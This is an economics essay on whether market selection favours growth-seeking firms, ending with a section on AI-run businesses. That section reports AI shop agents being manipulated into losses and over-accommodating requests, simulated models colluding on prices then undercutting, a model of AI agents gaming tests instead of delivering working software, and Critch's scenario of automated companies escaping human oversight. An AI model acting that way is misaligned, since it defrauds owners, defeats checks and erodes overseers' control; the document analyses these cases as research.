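If the owner of the less profitable firm is more patient and reinvests 98 per cent, his firm grows by 7.8 per cent a year, and the more profitable firm eventually disappears. Blume and Easley therefore claim only that profit maximizers drive out other firms whose owners are equally patient. A manager who reinvested everything would have the same effect on growth as an extremely patient owner. By this reasoning, a growth-maximizing firm can drive out a more efficient one if its managers do not waste too much of the profit they retain.

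Their result differs from Dutta and Radner's partly because the 2002 model has no randomness. A firm never needs a reserve against bad luck, so efficient firms don't die from a run of losses. Blume and Easley's firms can also expand at given prices without becoming less productive, so a patient owner always has a reason to reinvest, whereas in Dutta and Radner's model returns decrease until the owners do better to take the money out.

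Efficient firms can disappear even when all owners are equally patient, because prices change as firms grow. Blume and Easley give an example with two goods that consumers want to use together. If the firm that mainly makes one of them grows too large, that good becomes plentiful and its price falls. The firm then loses money and shrinks, the other good becomes too plentiful, and the market may never stabilize.

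Blume and Easley then added two firms with inferior technology. Two specialized firms could together have produced more of both goods from the same inputs. But when consumers were very unwilling to replace one good with the other, the specialized firms died out and only the inferior ones survived. One likely reason is that the inferior firms made a more balanced mix of goods, so swings in prices hurt them less. A firm whose capital rises by 50 per cent one year and falls by 40 per cent the next has lost a tenth of it, though its average annual return is positive. They note that if the two specialized firms merged and divided their capital sensibly, they would drive out the others. Expanding into a second business could therefore help a firm survive even if it made neither business more efficient.

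### Investors who keep unprofitable firms alive

The result changes again when firms can raise money from outside investors. If all investors correctly predicted what each firm would earn, they would fund only the most profitable ones. Inefficient firms would never start, so there would be none for selection to eliminate. If some investors are wrong, a badly run firm can continue as long as those investors have money to put into it. Blume and Easley conclude that selection then works on investors, and that firms succeed or fail along with their investors.

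Mistaken investors do not necessarily go broke. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, one of two investors always puts an eighth of his money into an inferior technology. The other expects the prices that would hold if everyone had correct expectations. Because not everyone does, his expectations are wrong too, and he sometimes earns less than the first investor. The second investor ends up with all the wealth only if he starts with more than 99.94 per cent of it. Blume and Easley chose the investors' behaviour to produce this outcome, so the example shows only that it is possible.

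Blume and Easley's 2007 survey describes when such investors do lose out. If people are equally patient and can trade claims on every future event that affects them, those with correct beliefs end up with the wealth. If some of these claims can't be traded, optimists may survive by saving more. They can bid up the price of an asset so far that better-informed people prefer to spend their money now. People who overrate growth companies could keep funding them for a long time, although the theory does not show how common this is.

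### More firms or more wealth

The share of firms that follow a policy can differ greatly from the share of wealth those firms hold. Dutta and Radner mention a related model, by Dutta and Rangarajan Sundaram, in which people meet at random and compete in pairs. The people are identical except that one group maximizes the expected profit from each encounter and the other maximizes the chance of avoiding bankruptcy in it.

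The cautious group always makes up more than half of the population and can come close to all of it. The profit maximizers fail more often, but they always hold at least half of the total wealth and may end up with nearly all of it. For example, 80 cautious people with 5 units of wealth each would hold 400 in total, while 20 profit maximizers with 30 each would hold 600.

Managers of a growth-seeking firm may want both survival and size, and this model separates the two. Caution helps a firm survive, but profit maximizers grow larger because they accept risks that are profitable on average. Neither group gives up expected profit just to become larger, so the model offers no support for the idea that selection favours growth at the expense of profit.

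### When a firm only has to beat a few rivals

In 1989 Mark Schaffer showed that profit maximizers are not necessarily the best survivors when a market has only a few firms, because a large firm can then affect its rivals' profits. If selection rewards whoever earns more than the others, a firm may gain from what biologists call spite, which here means giving up some profit to reduce its rivals' profits by more.

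In the earlier example of sales incentives, the price is 80 minus the combined output of two firms, and each unit costs 20 to make. When both firms maximize profit, each sells 20 units and earns 400. Suppose that one expands to 30 units while the other stays at 20. The price falls from 40 to 30, and the firms earn 300 and 200. The larger firm earns 100 less than before but more than its rival, so it can grow faster if both reinvest their profits. It gains this lead without any reaction from the rival, unlike an owner who uses a sales bonus to make a rival hold back.

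The rival can expand too. Once both firms sell 30 units, the price is 20, neither makes a profit, and neither can get ahead of the other by changing its output. If one cut back to 25 units, the price would rise to 25, and that firm would earn 125 while its rival earned 150. Selection for relative profit thus leads both firms to produce more than profit maximizers would, much as Baumol expected managers who value sales to do. Customers gain from the low price, while the owners earn only the normal return already counted in costs.

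Whether this helps growth-seeking firms in practice depends on how investors and lenders judge them. If they compare a firm only with its direct rivals, the one that earns 300 looks like the better choice. If they can also put their money into other industries, both firms may struggle to raise funds as their profits fall, and being ahead of a weak rival will not help much. The conflict disappears in a market with many small firms, because none of them can noticeably change the price. The output that earns a firm the most profit then also keeps it furthest ahead of the others.

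## In the data, do firms that put growth first end up larger or more profitable?

A firm that reinvests all its profit can become far larger than a more profitable rival, but only if it grows faster for decades. Researchers who have followed firms from year to year find that high profitability tends to last and that fast growth usually doesn't. Firms that grow fast without much profit keep the size they gained, but they seldom become highly profitable in the next few years. Most of this evidence comes from small and medium-sized businesses, which are very different from the large manager-controlled companies Marris described.

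### Two routes to profitable growth

Davidsson, Steffens and Fitzsimmons (2009), in *Growing profitable or growing from profits*, asked how firms come to combine high growth with high profitability. They grouped firms by growth and profitability, then checked which group each firm was in later. "Growth" firms had high growth but low or middling profit, and "Profit" firms had high profit but low or middling growth. "Stars" had both high growth and high profit, and "Poor" firms had neither.

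They used Swedish and Australian data. An earlier talk, *Om hönor och ägg* (Davidsson, Steffens and Fitzsimmons, 2005), gives figures for Australian businesses with fewer than 200 employees. Each comparison covers about 3,500 firms. Growth is relative to the industry average, and profitability is profit as a share of sales. The table shows where firms from the 1995 groups stood one and three years later.

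| Later group | Growth firms, 1 year | Profit firms, 1 year | Growth firms, 3 years | Profit firms, 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 9.6% | 28.1% | 9.0% | 16.7% |
| Profit | 4.6% | 29.1% | 5.5% | 25.1% |
| Poor | 31.7% | 9.1% | 23.2% | 10.6% |

After one year, Profit firms were about three times as likely as Growth firms to be Stars. After three years they were less than twice as likely, and when the researchers used return on capital instead, the gap narrowed to 14.4 per cent of Profit firms against 9.9 per cent of Growth firms. The talk still called trying to grow into profitability a doubtful and risky strategy. The pattern held for firms of every size and age, though there was some support for putting growth first in retailing.

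*Questioning the Growth Dogma* (Ben-Hafaïedh and Hamelin, 2022) repeated the study on more than 650,000 firms from 2011 to 2019, a sample covering close to 40 per cent of the European Union's small and medium-sized firms. Firms that began with high profit were about 2.5 times as likely to become Stars as those that began with high growth, according to *Growth or profitability*, an interview published by Ben-Hafaïedh's business school, IÉSEG. The result held in each of 28 countries and over periods of one to seven years.

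The pattern is well established, but comparing Growth and Profit firms cannot show what growth itself does, because the two groups differ in both how fast they have grown and how profitable they are. *Is “Grow Your Business Fast at All Cost” a Sound Strategy?*, an article from Davidsson's university, QUT, nonetheless treats the question as settled.

### Profit lasts longer than growth

A fairer test of growth is to compare firms that were similarly profitable but had grown at different speeds. Rivard (2014), which repeated the Australian design for the Canadian government, and *The Performance of Young Firms* (Steffens, Davidsson and Fitzsimmons, 2006) both give enough detail to do this. The next table adds up their figures to show how many firms in each starting group had fast growth or high profit a year later. The Canadian figures cover 2006 to 2011 and the Australian ones 1995 to 1996.

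| Starting position | Fast growth next year, Canada | High profit next year, Canada | Fast growth next year, Australia | High profit next year, Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast growth, low profit | 40% | 21% | 31% | 15% |
| Slow growth, low profit | 39% | 21% | 29% | 12% |
| Slow growth, high profit | 36% | 57% | 27% | 55% |
| Fast growth, high profit | 40% | 59% | 31% | 56% |

A firm's starting category made almost no difference to its chance of growing fast in the following year, but its chance of high profit depended heavily on whether it was already profitable. Profit firms became Stars more often because they stayed profitable and some of them then happened to grow. They were no more likely to grow fast than unprofitable firms that had also been growing slowly.

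Unprofitable firms that grew fast were about as likely to become highly profitable as unprofitable firms that did not. Fast growth rarely raised low profits within a year, but it did not obviously reduce them further. A manager with an unprofitable product would not necessarily have done better by growing the firm more slowly.

QUT's article suggests that a small but very profitable firm probably has a product that customers value well above its cost and that competitors cannot match. A firm without such a product has to attract customers with low prices and expensive marketing. This would explain why profitability lasts. It also means many Profit firms had a better business to begin with, whatever policy their managers followed.

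Rivard's statistical model supports this reading. Before adjustment, Profit firms were 15 percentage points more likely than Growth firms to be Stars the next year. The gap fell to about 8 points when Rivard controlled for debt, size, wages, other characteristics and lasting unobserved differences between firms. So roughly half of the original advantage came from these differences between firms rather than from their position the year before.

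### How long fast growth lasts

Coad, Daunfeldt and colleagues also stress in *High-growth firms* (2014) that high growth does not persist and that it is hard to predict which firms will achieve it. James Derbyshire and Elizabeth Garnsey followed almost 40,000 firms that started in Britain in 2005. Over four years, 31 per cent grew in at least one year, but only three firms grew in all four. Chance alone would give much the same result. If every firm had a 9 per cent chance of growing each year, regardless of its past, about 31 per cent would grow at least once and two or three firms would grow every year.

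A temporary spell of faster growth still leaves a firm larger. Suppose two firms each have sales of 100. One grows by 30 per cent in the first year and the other by 5 per cent, and both then grow by 5 per cent a year. After ten years the first firm is still 24 per cent larger, the same lead it had after one year. In the theoretical example, the reinvesting firm had to grow about twice as fast as its rival for 40 years to end up seven times as large.

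Large companies whose managers want growth may be better able to sustain it than the small businesses in most of these samples. In a 2007 study of French manufacturers, Alex Coad found that small firms' growth tended to reverse the following year, while larger firms' growth tended to continue.

Penrose argued that a fast-growing firm may slow down because its managers are overstretched. In *Acquisitive and Organic Growth in Penrose's Theory*, Lucini-Paioni, Desyllas and colleagues (2026) found that after Dutch firms grew by expanding their existing business, this internal growth slowed. They also found that buying other companies reduced a firm's internal growth at first but later raised it, particularly when the acquired business was moderately related to the buyer's own. This fits Penrose's account, in which managers are busy absorbing an acquisition before they can make use of it. The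 slowdown after internal growth is weaker evidence for her theory because it may be chance.

### Do profitable firms grow faster?

Friedman expected profitable firms to acquire resources and expand, which would make growth follow profit, but researchers have found only a weak connection. In studies that Steffens and colleagues reviewed, most correlations between growth and profit were between 0.06 and 0.18, where 0 means the two are unrelated and 1 means they move together exactly. One study within a single industry found a correlation of 0.39.

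In a study that followed firms for four years, the correlation between profit and growth was 0.13, so differences in profit account for less than 2 per cent of the variation in growth. If both measures follow a bell curve, the more profitable of two randomly chosen firms grows faster about 54 per cent of the time. Even with a correlation of 0.39, it would do so only 63 per cent of the time.

Part of the connection between growth and profit comes from differences between industries. Steffens and colleagues describe a 1990 review of 320 studies, 88 of which examined growth. Growth was associated with higher financial performance when researchers compared firms across industries, but hardly at all among firms in the same industry. A booming industry raises the growth and profit of its members, so the pattern across industries is not evidence that a firm gains by outgrowing its direct competitors.

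Studies that look at later growth find a similarly weak effect. *The growth-profitability nexus among Swedish SMEs* (2015) reports that profitability had a statistically significant positive effect on growth among 26,721 firms, though even a small effect can be significant in a sample that large. In another 2007 study of French manufacturers, Coad found a positive but very small effect, and suggested that one might as well treat a firm's profit rate and its later growth as independent. In 2010 Giulio Bottazzi, Giovanni Dosi and colleagues compared French and Italian manufacturers and found that productivity and profitability explained only a few per cent of the differences in growth.

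These results count against the version of market selection in which the most profitable firms dominate by reinvesting, but they do not show that growth-seeking firms win instead. The link between profit and growth would also be weak if many profitable firms were in mature markets and paid out their profits, as value-maximizing managers should when they have no good projects left. Studies of individual firms also leave out what owners earn by investing those dividends elsewhere.

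### Does the market remove weak firms?

Selection can also work by forcing weak firms to close. Economists have often tested this by measuring productivity as revenue relative to inputs, which mixes efficiency with price. Suppose two concrete plants each spend 100 on inputs. One makes 120 units and sells them at 0.95, for revenue of 114. The other makes 110 units and sells them at 1.10, for revenue of 121. The first plant is more efficient, but the second is more profitable and looks more productive by the revenue measure.

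In 2008, Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and Chad Syverson separated efficiency from profitability, using data on both quantities and prices for American plants that made simple products such as concrete, bread and sugar. Efficient plants were more likely to survive, but strong demand for a plant's output mattered more. Survival therefore depended on profitability, and efficiency helped only as one source of it. New plants also charged less than established ones, so the usual measure understated their efficiency.

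Cutting prices to grow lowers a firm's margin, which reduces its profit and so its chance of survival. But Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson found in a 2016 study that plants built up demand largely through their own past production, not simply by getting older. Selling more now can therefore increase later demand, which is the usual justification for putting growth first, though the gain may not be worth the profit given up on early sales.

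In *Competition and Anomalies Redux*, Huffman, Pierce and colleagues (2026) studied poor decisions directly. From 2017 to 2019, a car manufacturer offered its American dealers a choice between two bonus contracts, one with a higher annual fee and larger bonuses. In 20 per cent of cases, a participating dealer would have earned more from the other contract or from staying out of the scheme. The mistake cost an average of $18,453 a year, and many dealers could have avoided it by looking at their past sales.

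Dealers who faced more competition made better choices. Huffman and colleagues estimate that dealers would make the wrong choice 34 per cent of the time in a monopoly and 16 per cent under perfect competition. The effect of competition was almost unchanged when they left out the 461 dealers who exited during the period, and competition had no significant effect on how many dealers exited. It worked mainly by improving the decisions of dealers who stayed in business. The paper cites a similar finding by Matthew Backus (2020) for ready-mix concrete.

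This supports Friedman's conclusion that competition makes firms act more like profit maximizers, but through a different mechanism from the one he stressed. However, three years is a short time to see firms fail, and the average mistake cost only about 6 per cent of what the average bonus contract paid. Mistakes are also easier to correct than preferences. A dealer who learns that he has picked the wrong contract has good reason to switch, whereas a manager who likes running a large firm may keep expanding it even after learning what this costs the owners.

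The survival advantage that Dutta and Radner found for cautious firms builds up over decades, so a study that covers eight years cannot confirm or refute it.

### Missing failures and rare successes

Studying only surviving firms can make a risky policy look better than it is. Suppose 100 firms put growth first and 30 of them close, while 100 put profit first and 10 close. If 14 of the growth-first firms and 18 of the profit-first firms become Stars, the success rate among survivors is 20 per cent for both groups, but the rate among all the firms that started is 14 per cent for growth-first firms and 18 per cent for profit-first firms.

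Rivard's sample has this problem because it includes only firms with complete records for every year. The Australian data include closures. In the first year, 10.0 per cent of the firms with fast growth and low profit closed, as did 10.5 per cent of those with slow growth and high profit. Steffens and colleagues warn against counting every exit as a failure, because a firm also leaves the sample when its owner sells it for a large sum.

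Growth may make new firms more likely to fail even when it helps those that survive. In the 2013 version of *Untangling the relationships among growth, profitability and survival in new firms*, a study of knowledge-intensive start-ups in Sweden, Frédéric Delmar, Alexander McKelvie and Karl Wennberg reported that profitability improved both survival and growth. They found that growth raised later profitability but lowered the chance of survival, a risk that a study of survivors alone would have missed.

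A count of Stars also doesn't measure how successful each one becomes. In the example of a venture fund with 20 companies, fast expansion doubled the fund's expected return although only two of the companies were likely to succeed. A researcher who counted successes would have called it the worse policy. Ben-Hafaïedh accepts that putting growth first can be reasonable in new markets where the winner takes almost everything. A young Amazon or Uber would have counted as a Growth firm for years, and one firm among hundreds of thousands would hardly have changed the average.

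### Sales, staff and profit

Researchers measure growth by sales, employees or assets, and the choice can affect the result. If a firm's sales rise by 10 while its costs stay the same, its profit rises by 10. If it hires staff who cost 10 and its sales stay the same, its profit falls by 10. Sales growth will therefore tend to accompany rising profit, and staff growth will tend to accompany falling profit, whatever the managers aim for.

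Steffens and colleagues cite a study by Gideon Markman and William Gartner of companies on the Inc. 500, a list of fast-growing American firms. Sales growth and staff growth both had a weak negative correlation with the change in profit, but only the correlation for staff growth was statistically significant. Profitable firms were still more likely to become Stars when Ben-Hafaïedh and Hamelin used other measures of growth and profit.

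### What the managers were trying to do

A firm with fast growth and low profit is not necessarily trying to maximize growth. Steffens and colleagues give the example of two such firms, both of which count as Growth firms. One is deliberately building up its size to lower its costs, and expects high profits later. The other is run by an inexperienced entrepreneur who has set prices too low because he does not understand his costs.

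Car dealers show how easily an outsider could misread a firm's sales. Under the more generous 2017 contract, a dealer who beat last year's sales for the month by less than 6 per cent received $200 for every car sold. Above 6 per cent, the bonus rose to $500 for every car, including those already sold. For a dealer who had sold 60 cars in the same month a year earlier, selling 63 would earn a bonus of $12,600, while selling 64 would earn $32,000. The 64th car would add $19,400 to the bonus, so even a dealer who cared only about profit would be willing to sell it at a heavy loss.

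Surveys suggest that few small firms are trying to grow as fast as they can. In one that Steffens and colleagues cite, 40 per cent of business founders believed that doubling their firm's size would not raise their own income. In another, no owner-manager called growth in employment an important goal. The Growth firms in these samples therefore probably include few true growth maximizers and are mostly investors, strugglers and firms that had one good year.

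Robert Baum and Edwin Locke surveyed the chief executives of small American woodworking firms about their growth goals, then measured the firms' growth over the following six years. Firms whose chief executives had set higher goals grew faster. Managers' aims therefore seem to affect growth, even though much of it looks like chance from the outside. But the study measured success by growth, so it could not show whether the owners would have been richer if the chief executives had set lower goals.

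## Would firms run by AI managers behave like growth-maximizing firms?

Baumol, Marris and Galbraith argued that managers pursue growth for what they gain from it, such as pay, promotion and a safer job. An AI manager, meaning an AI system that sets a company's prices, orders and staffing largely on its own, has no salary or career. If it expands a firm further than suits the owners, that aim must come from its instructions, its training, or a process that copies expansionist systems more often than others. The theory's account of what limits growth doesn't depend on salaries, and AI managers could greatly change some of those limits.

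### Instructions, training and resources

In 2025 the AI developer Anthropic let a version of its Claude model run a small shop in its office. Willison's *Project Vend* reproduces part of the instructions. They told the model to generate profits, warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero, and told it not to order far more stock than it had room for. An owner who preferred growth could tell an AI manager to pursue that instead, but the manager would then be carrying out the owner's policy, so Marris's conflict between managers and owners would not arise.

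Conflict is more likely when an AI system decides for itself what a vague instruction means. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second AI agent that the company later added as the shop's chief executive. This agent set a revenue target of $15,000 for the quarter, forbade profit margins below 50 per cent, and told the shopkeeper to "Build the empire." A revenue target with a minimum margin is close to Baumol's sales maximization. But Anthropic had given the agent a tool for setting targets, which already encouraged it to manage that way.

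Training could also leave a system with an aim that its owners don't share. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, model agents that must choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. If the training environment rewards only completed tasks, selection favours agents that always put the task first, and these agents fail once conduct matters too. Similarly, a system trained in business simulations that reward only revenue might pursue revenue in a real company. Brennan and colleagues did not study firms, so this is an extrapolation from their model.

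An AI manager might also want a larger firm because it would help the manager achieve other goals. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) points out that money, energy and especially computing power help with almost any long-term goal. A manager that reasoned this way would keep profit in the firm, because it could not use money paid out as dividends. It would even accept projects that earned less than the owners could get elsewhere, which is Jensen's free cash flow problem with an AI as the manager. It would still avoid steady losses, because these use up the resources it needs.

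### Critch's automated companies

In 2021 the AI researcher Andrew Critch described how automated companies might expand production without serving people. In his story, managers gradually hand their decisions to software that makes better ones. The most automated companies negotiate and trade faster than the rest, so they win business and increasingly deal with one another. Eventually they supply each other with materials, machines and power, and no longer need anyone outside the network, which Critch called a "production web". He loosely described each company's objective as maximizing production in its sector, although the real objective would be whatever the software had picked up in training. Boards can no longer tell whether the companies serve human interests, and the companies end up consuming resources people need to survive.

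These companies are an extreme version of the reinvesting firm in the theory of market selection. Their owners can sell shares to one another, but as a group they can consume only what the companies produce for people. In Critch's story, that output dwindles to nothing.

Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, objected that competition alone would not bring this about. An AI manager that did what its owners wanted could compete as hard as any other, pay them the profits, and warn them of the danger while there was time to agree on rules. In his view, the story depends on AI systems that don't do what their owners want. Critch thought obedience to owners would not be enough, because companies can also harm outsiders. He is right, but value-maximizing firms also pollute when they don't have to pay for it, so this part of his argument does not depend on managers seeking growth.

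### Shops run by language models

Anthropic's AI shopkeeper lost money at first, partly because employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. With newer models, better tools and compulsory price checks, it rarely had a loss-making week. A second AI agent, acting as chief executive, was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent after it arrived, but it approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused, and refunds tripled. The business spread to New York and London because employees there wanted a shop and Anthropic agreed, so the expansion is not evidence about the AI's aims.

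A newspaper tried a similar arrangement in its office. According to Futurism, the AI started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ran out of money.

Andon Labs, the start-up that ran these experiments with Anthropic, has since opened larger businesses. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes a San Francisco shop that Andon Labs handed to Luna, an agent based on Claude, with $100,000 to spend. Luna forecast a profit within three months but placed large, unnecessary orders, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. After four months the shop was down $62,000, Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports. Luna had approved every request for time off, including some that left the shop unstaffed and forced it to close, and had responded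 to 27 late arrivals with reassurance. Luna was not responsible for all of the shop's difficulties, since Andon Labs had signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, or $30,000 over four months.

Mona, an agent based on Google's Gemini, began running a Stockholm café in April 2026 with a budget of $21,000. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that about a month later Mona had spent over $16,000 and sold $5,700 of food and drink. It had ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, as well as canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. On some days it ordered bread too late, and the staff had to stop selling sandwiches. An Andon Labs employee suggested that old orders had dropped out of the limited amount of text the model can process at once. This explanation fits both the surplus gloves and the missing bread, whereas a manager trying to maximize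 sales would have made sure there was enough bread.

The café was still losing money in November. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many of those days, running the AI cost at least as much as the café took in.

Andon Labs also tests models in simulation. In Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year and is scored on the money it has at the end. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000. In a competitive version, three models ran rival machines and could email one another. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.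 That balance is not comparable with the $63,000 estimate because the machines competed for customers. Undercutting the agreed price wins market share, but it is also the most profitable move while the others keep to that price, so it does not show whether GPT-5.6 Sol was pursuing market share or profit.

The AI managers in these experiments have mostly earned too little, and some have bought too much stock, but none has clearly over-expanded a business. Their faults look more like poor memory and a tendency to please people. Anthropic suspects that many of the problems came from training its models to be helpful. Luna's leniency is closer to the "quiet life" that Bertrand and Mullainathan found at companies protected from takeovers than to empire-building.

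However, the experiments gave the AI managers little opportunity to expand. A model in Vending-Bench cannot buy a second machine, and the founders of Andon Labs say they don't want a chain of shops. A better test of Marris's theory would let an AI manager choose between paying the firm's profit to the owner and spending it on another shop that would earn a lower return than the owner could get elsewhere.

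### Does copying managers remove the Penrose effect?

In Penrose's theory, a firm can grow only as fast as its experienced managers can train new ones. A company with a good AI manager could start a second copy at once, with the same training and files. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) builds on this difference with a model in which the supply of skilled people is fixed, but a firm can run as many copies of an AI worker as it is willing to buy computing power for.

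A copy of an AI café manager knows no more about hotels than the original does, so a firm that copies its managers still has to learn each new business. Copies also share the original's weaknesses. Anthropic found that its chief executive agent had many of the same blind spots as its shopkeeper agent, because both ran on the same model.

Imas and colleagues illustrate this with a firm that needs both coding and writing. Its competence is

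competence = 2 ÷ (1/average coding skill + 1/average writing skill),

so a serious weakness in one skill drags down the whole. A coder with skills of 9 and 1 has a competence of only 1.8, and so does a writer with skills of 1 and 9. A team with equal numbers of each averages 5 in both skills and has a competence of 5. Now suppose an AI scores 4 in both. It is more than twice as competent as either person alone, but a firm made up of its copies stays at 4, below the human team.

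The size of a firm in their example depends on a separate ability, coordination, which measures how well its members build on one another's work. Output per worker is highest when the number of workers is

best size = 1.75 ÷ (1 − coordination) − 1.

| Coordination | Best size of firm |
|---|---|
| 0.75 (human specialists) | 6 |
| 0.90 | 16.5 |
| 0.97 | 57 |
| 0.99 | 174 |
| 1 or more | No maximum |

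Competence does not appear in the formula, so more skilled AI workers would raise output at every firm size without giving the firm a reason to take on more of them. But when coordination is close to 1, a small improvement in it could make the best firm several times larger, and past that point only the size of the market limits the firm. The example puts a ceiling on a firm's size, whereas Penrose's limit applies to its growth rate.

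Today's AI systems appear to be well short of that point. Imas and colleagues cite benchmark studies in which teams of AI agents failed on 41 to 87 per cent of tasks and adding agents lowered performance on step-by-step planning by 39 to 70 per cent. A company that copied its AI manager a hundred times today might therefore avoid having to train new managers but have trouble coordinating the copies.

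Demand is harder to predict. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies have served people partly because they depended on human labor. If AI systems take over that work, wages may fund less spending, and companies may sell more to other companies and less to households. Consumer demand would then limit growth less than it does now. The size of this effect depends on who owns the companies, because owners can still spend their dividends.

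If copying AI managers makes expansion cheaper, value-maximizing firms should grow faster too. In the worked example of Marris's model, the return on capital is 0.12 − 5g², where g is the growth rate. Suppose cheap copies of managers cut the coefficient on g² from 5 to 2.5, and the takeover constraint stays at a valuation ratio of 1.05.

| | Before | With cheaper expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of value-maximizing firm | 2.25% | 5.5% |
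| Growth of growth-maximizing firm | 6.0% | 8.8% |
| Value lost to owners by maximizing growth | 14% | 18% |

An AI-run company that grows at 5.5 per cent may be doing what its owners want, even if a human-run company in the same business could not grow that fast without hurting its owners. The manager's motive also matters more, because a firm that can expand easily has more room to expand too far. The company would still have to pay for computing power and wait for data centres to supply it, so its growth would depend more on finance and less on managers' time.

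### Who owns the firm and who can replace the manager?

Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal form, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", which identifiable people would own and AI systems would run. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. The owner would give an AI manager a digital certificate, and the law would treat an action as the company's only if it carried that certificate. The aim is to let courts determine who is responsible when an AI system causes harm.

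This design separates ownership from control even when there is only one owner. Arbel and colleagues expect the A-corps that survive competition to have goals that generally match those of their top AI managers. They see this as an advantage, because a company with consistent goals responds predictably to the threat of damages. It benefits the owners only if the manager's goals include paying them. Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, currently requires directors to be human, so an AI manager there works under a board that can overrule it.

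Owners who keep that power can replace an AI manager far more easily than shareholders in Marris's day could replace a chief executive. They don't need a takeover, and they owe the outgoing manager no severance pay. Andon Labs told KTVU that it plans to switch its shop to the best available model as new ones come out. But if most companies use a few similar models, the replacement may have the same fault.

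The developer that supplies the model may have a stronger interest in the firm's size than the model does. A developer that charges by use earns more when the firm grows and its AI manager makes more decisions. Shareholders would then have to worry about the developer's incentives much as Baumol worried about executives' pay.

### Can prices discipline an AI manager?

Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models firms whose AI agents care about profit and also about something the owners don't value. Each owner installs a fixed amount of computing capacity. The agent divides it between useful work and an unauthorized task, such as passing performance tests without delivering software that works. It chooses the division that maximizes

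share of profit expected to survive × profit + proxy score.

The proxy score is the agent's reward for the unauthorized task. Each extra unit of capacity the agent diverts to this task raises the score by less than the last, so the agent stops when another unit would reduce expected profit by more than it would raise the score.

Price changes partly restrain agents from diverting capacity. If agents everywhere divert it, workers have less useful computing, so firms want fewer workers and wages fall. Cheaper labour then makes the remaining useful computing more profitable. With the values in Pinter's main illustration, and ignoring any risk of loss, diverting half of all capacity would lower wages by 13 per cent and raise the profit from one more unit of useful computing by 74 per cent. That profit would rise by 59 per cent even if wages stayed the same, because useful computing would be scarcer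 within each firm, so falling wages supply the smaller part of the restraint in this example.

Pinter then adds a risk that all firms share. The more capacity agents divert, the more likely an event, such as a failure in a system that many firms use, will destroy part of the economy's output. The event reduces profit but leaves the proxy score unchanged. An agent that expects a loss therefore has less reason to do useful work, and if all agents respond this way, they make the loss more likely.

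In the illustration, the event destroys 99 per cent of output, and the agents' expectations can be self-fulfilling. If they expect little diversion, they divert about 3 per cent of capacity and the chance of the event is about 14 per cent. If they expect a lot, they divert about 87 per cent and the event is almost certain. A third possibility, at about 35 per cent, is unstable.

Pinter chose these values to show that several outcomes are possible. He also asked AI models for plausible values, and each of the twelve sets they gave implied a single outcome, with agents diverting between 1 and 7 per cent of capacity. This is weak evidence that the danger is small, because the AI models' guesses about diversion largely determined the result.

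Pinter's agent does not maximize growth. It cannot add capacity, it gains nothing from running a larger firm, and its diversion reduces the firm's output. Any excessive expansion in the model comes from the owners, who each ignore how their own investment raises wages and adds to the shared risk. Under certain conditions, everyone would gain if all the owners invested slightly less. In a version with two industries, the owners may instead invest too little.

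If an AI manager did seek growth, expanding the firm would raise wages and lower the price of its product, leaving less profit to reinvest. Marris's model already includes a restraint of this kind.

### Selection without motives

AI managers might come to favour growth even if nobody gave them that aim, if companies copied the AI managers of firms that expanded. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, tested whether a market can change AI agents' behaviour in this way. In each run, 20 agents had to solve arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers over 25 rounds. The agents all used the same Claude model and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task.

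Every agent began with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for each answer, right or wrong. In one market, agents paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer. In the other, they paid 1 unit for each token, or piece of text, they produced, and nothing for mistakes. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one took its place, using a reworded version of the prompt from one of the five most profitable agents. The agents did not know the payment rules, received no feedback and had no memory, so they could not plan for the market.

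Pilgrim and colleagues ran each market ten times. They also ran ten trials with no payments, removing agents at random, to see how much prompts changed without selection.

| | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge for each token | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Random removal | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

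In the market that charged for tokens, agents ended up nearly always wrong, although the market neither rewarded nor punished accuracy. Agents that wrote less also did less reasoning, and prompts such as "You are a silent calculator" spread. When removal was random, accuracy tended to rise, though not by a statistically significant amount, so the fall in accuracy in the token market is strong evidence of selection. Part of the improvement in the other market may have come from the way the model reworded prompts.

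By the end, selection had not made every business profitable. With 94 per cent accuracy, the average agent in the first market earned about 70 a round. The average agent in the token market still lost about 60 a round, because it spent 160 and took in 100.

The experiment confirms Alchian's point that selection can work without anyone understanding it, but it does not support the idea that selection favours growth. An agent could not expand by reinvesting its earnings, and the market copied agents according to their profit. The market also paid for answers that no real customer would keep buying. The result applies best to work whose quality buyers cannot easily check.

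### Why selection might favour serving people

In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) ask when selection would favour AI systems that benefit people. They consider lineages of AI systems whose copies share the same technology and so can all fail at once. An aligned copy uses some of its resources to help people, while a self-directed copy uses all of them to make more copies. After a failure, people help restore the systems, and they may favour those that helped them.

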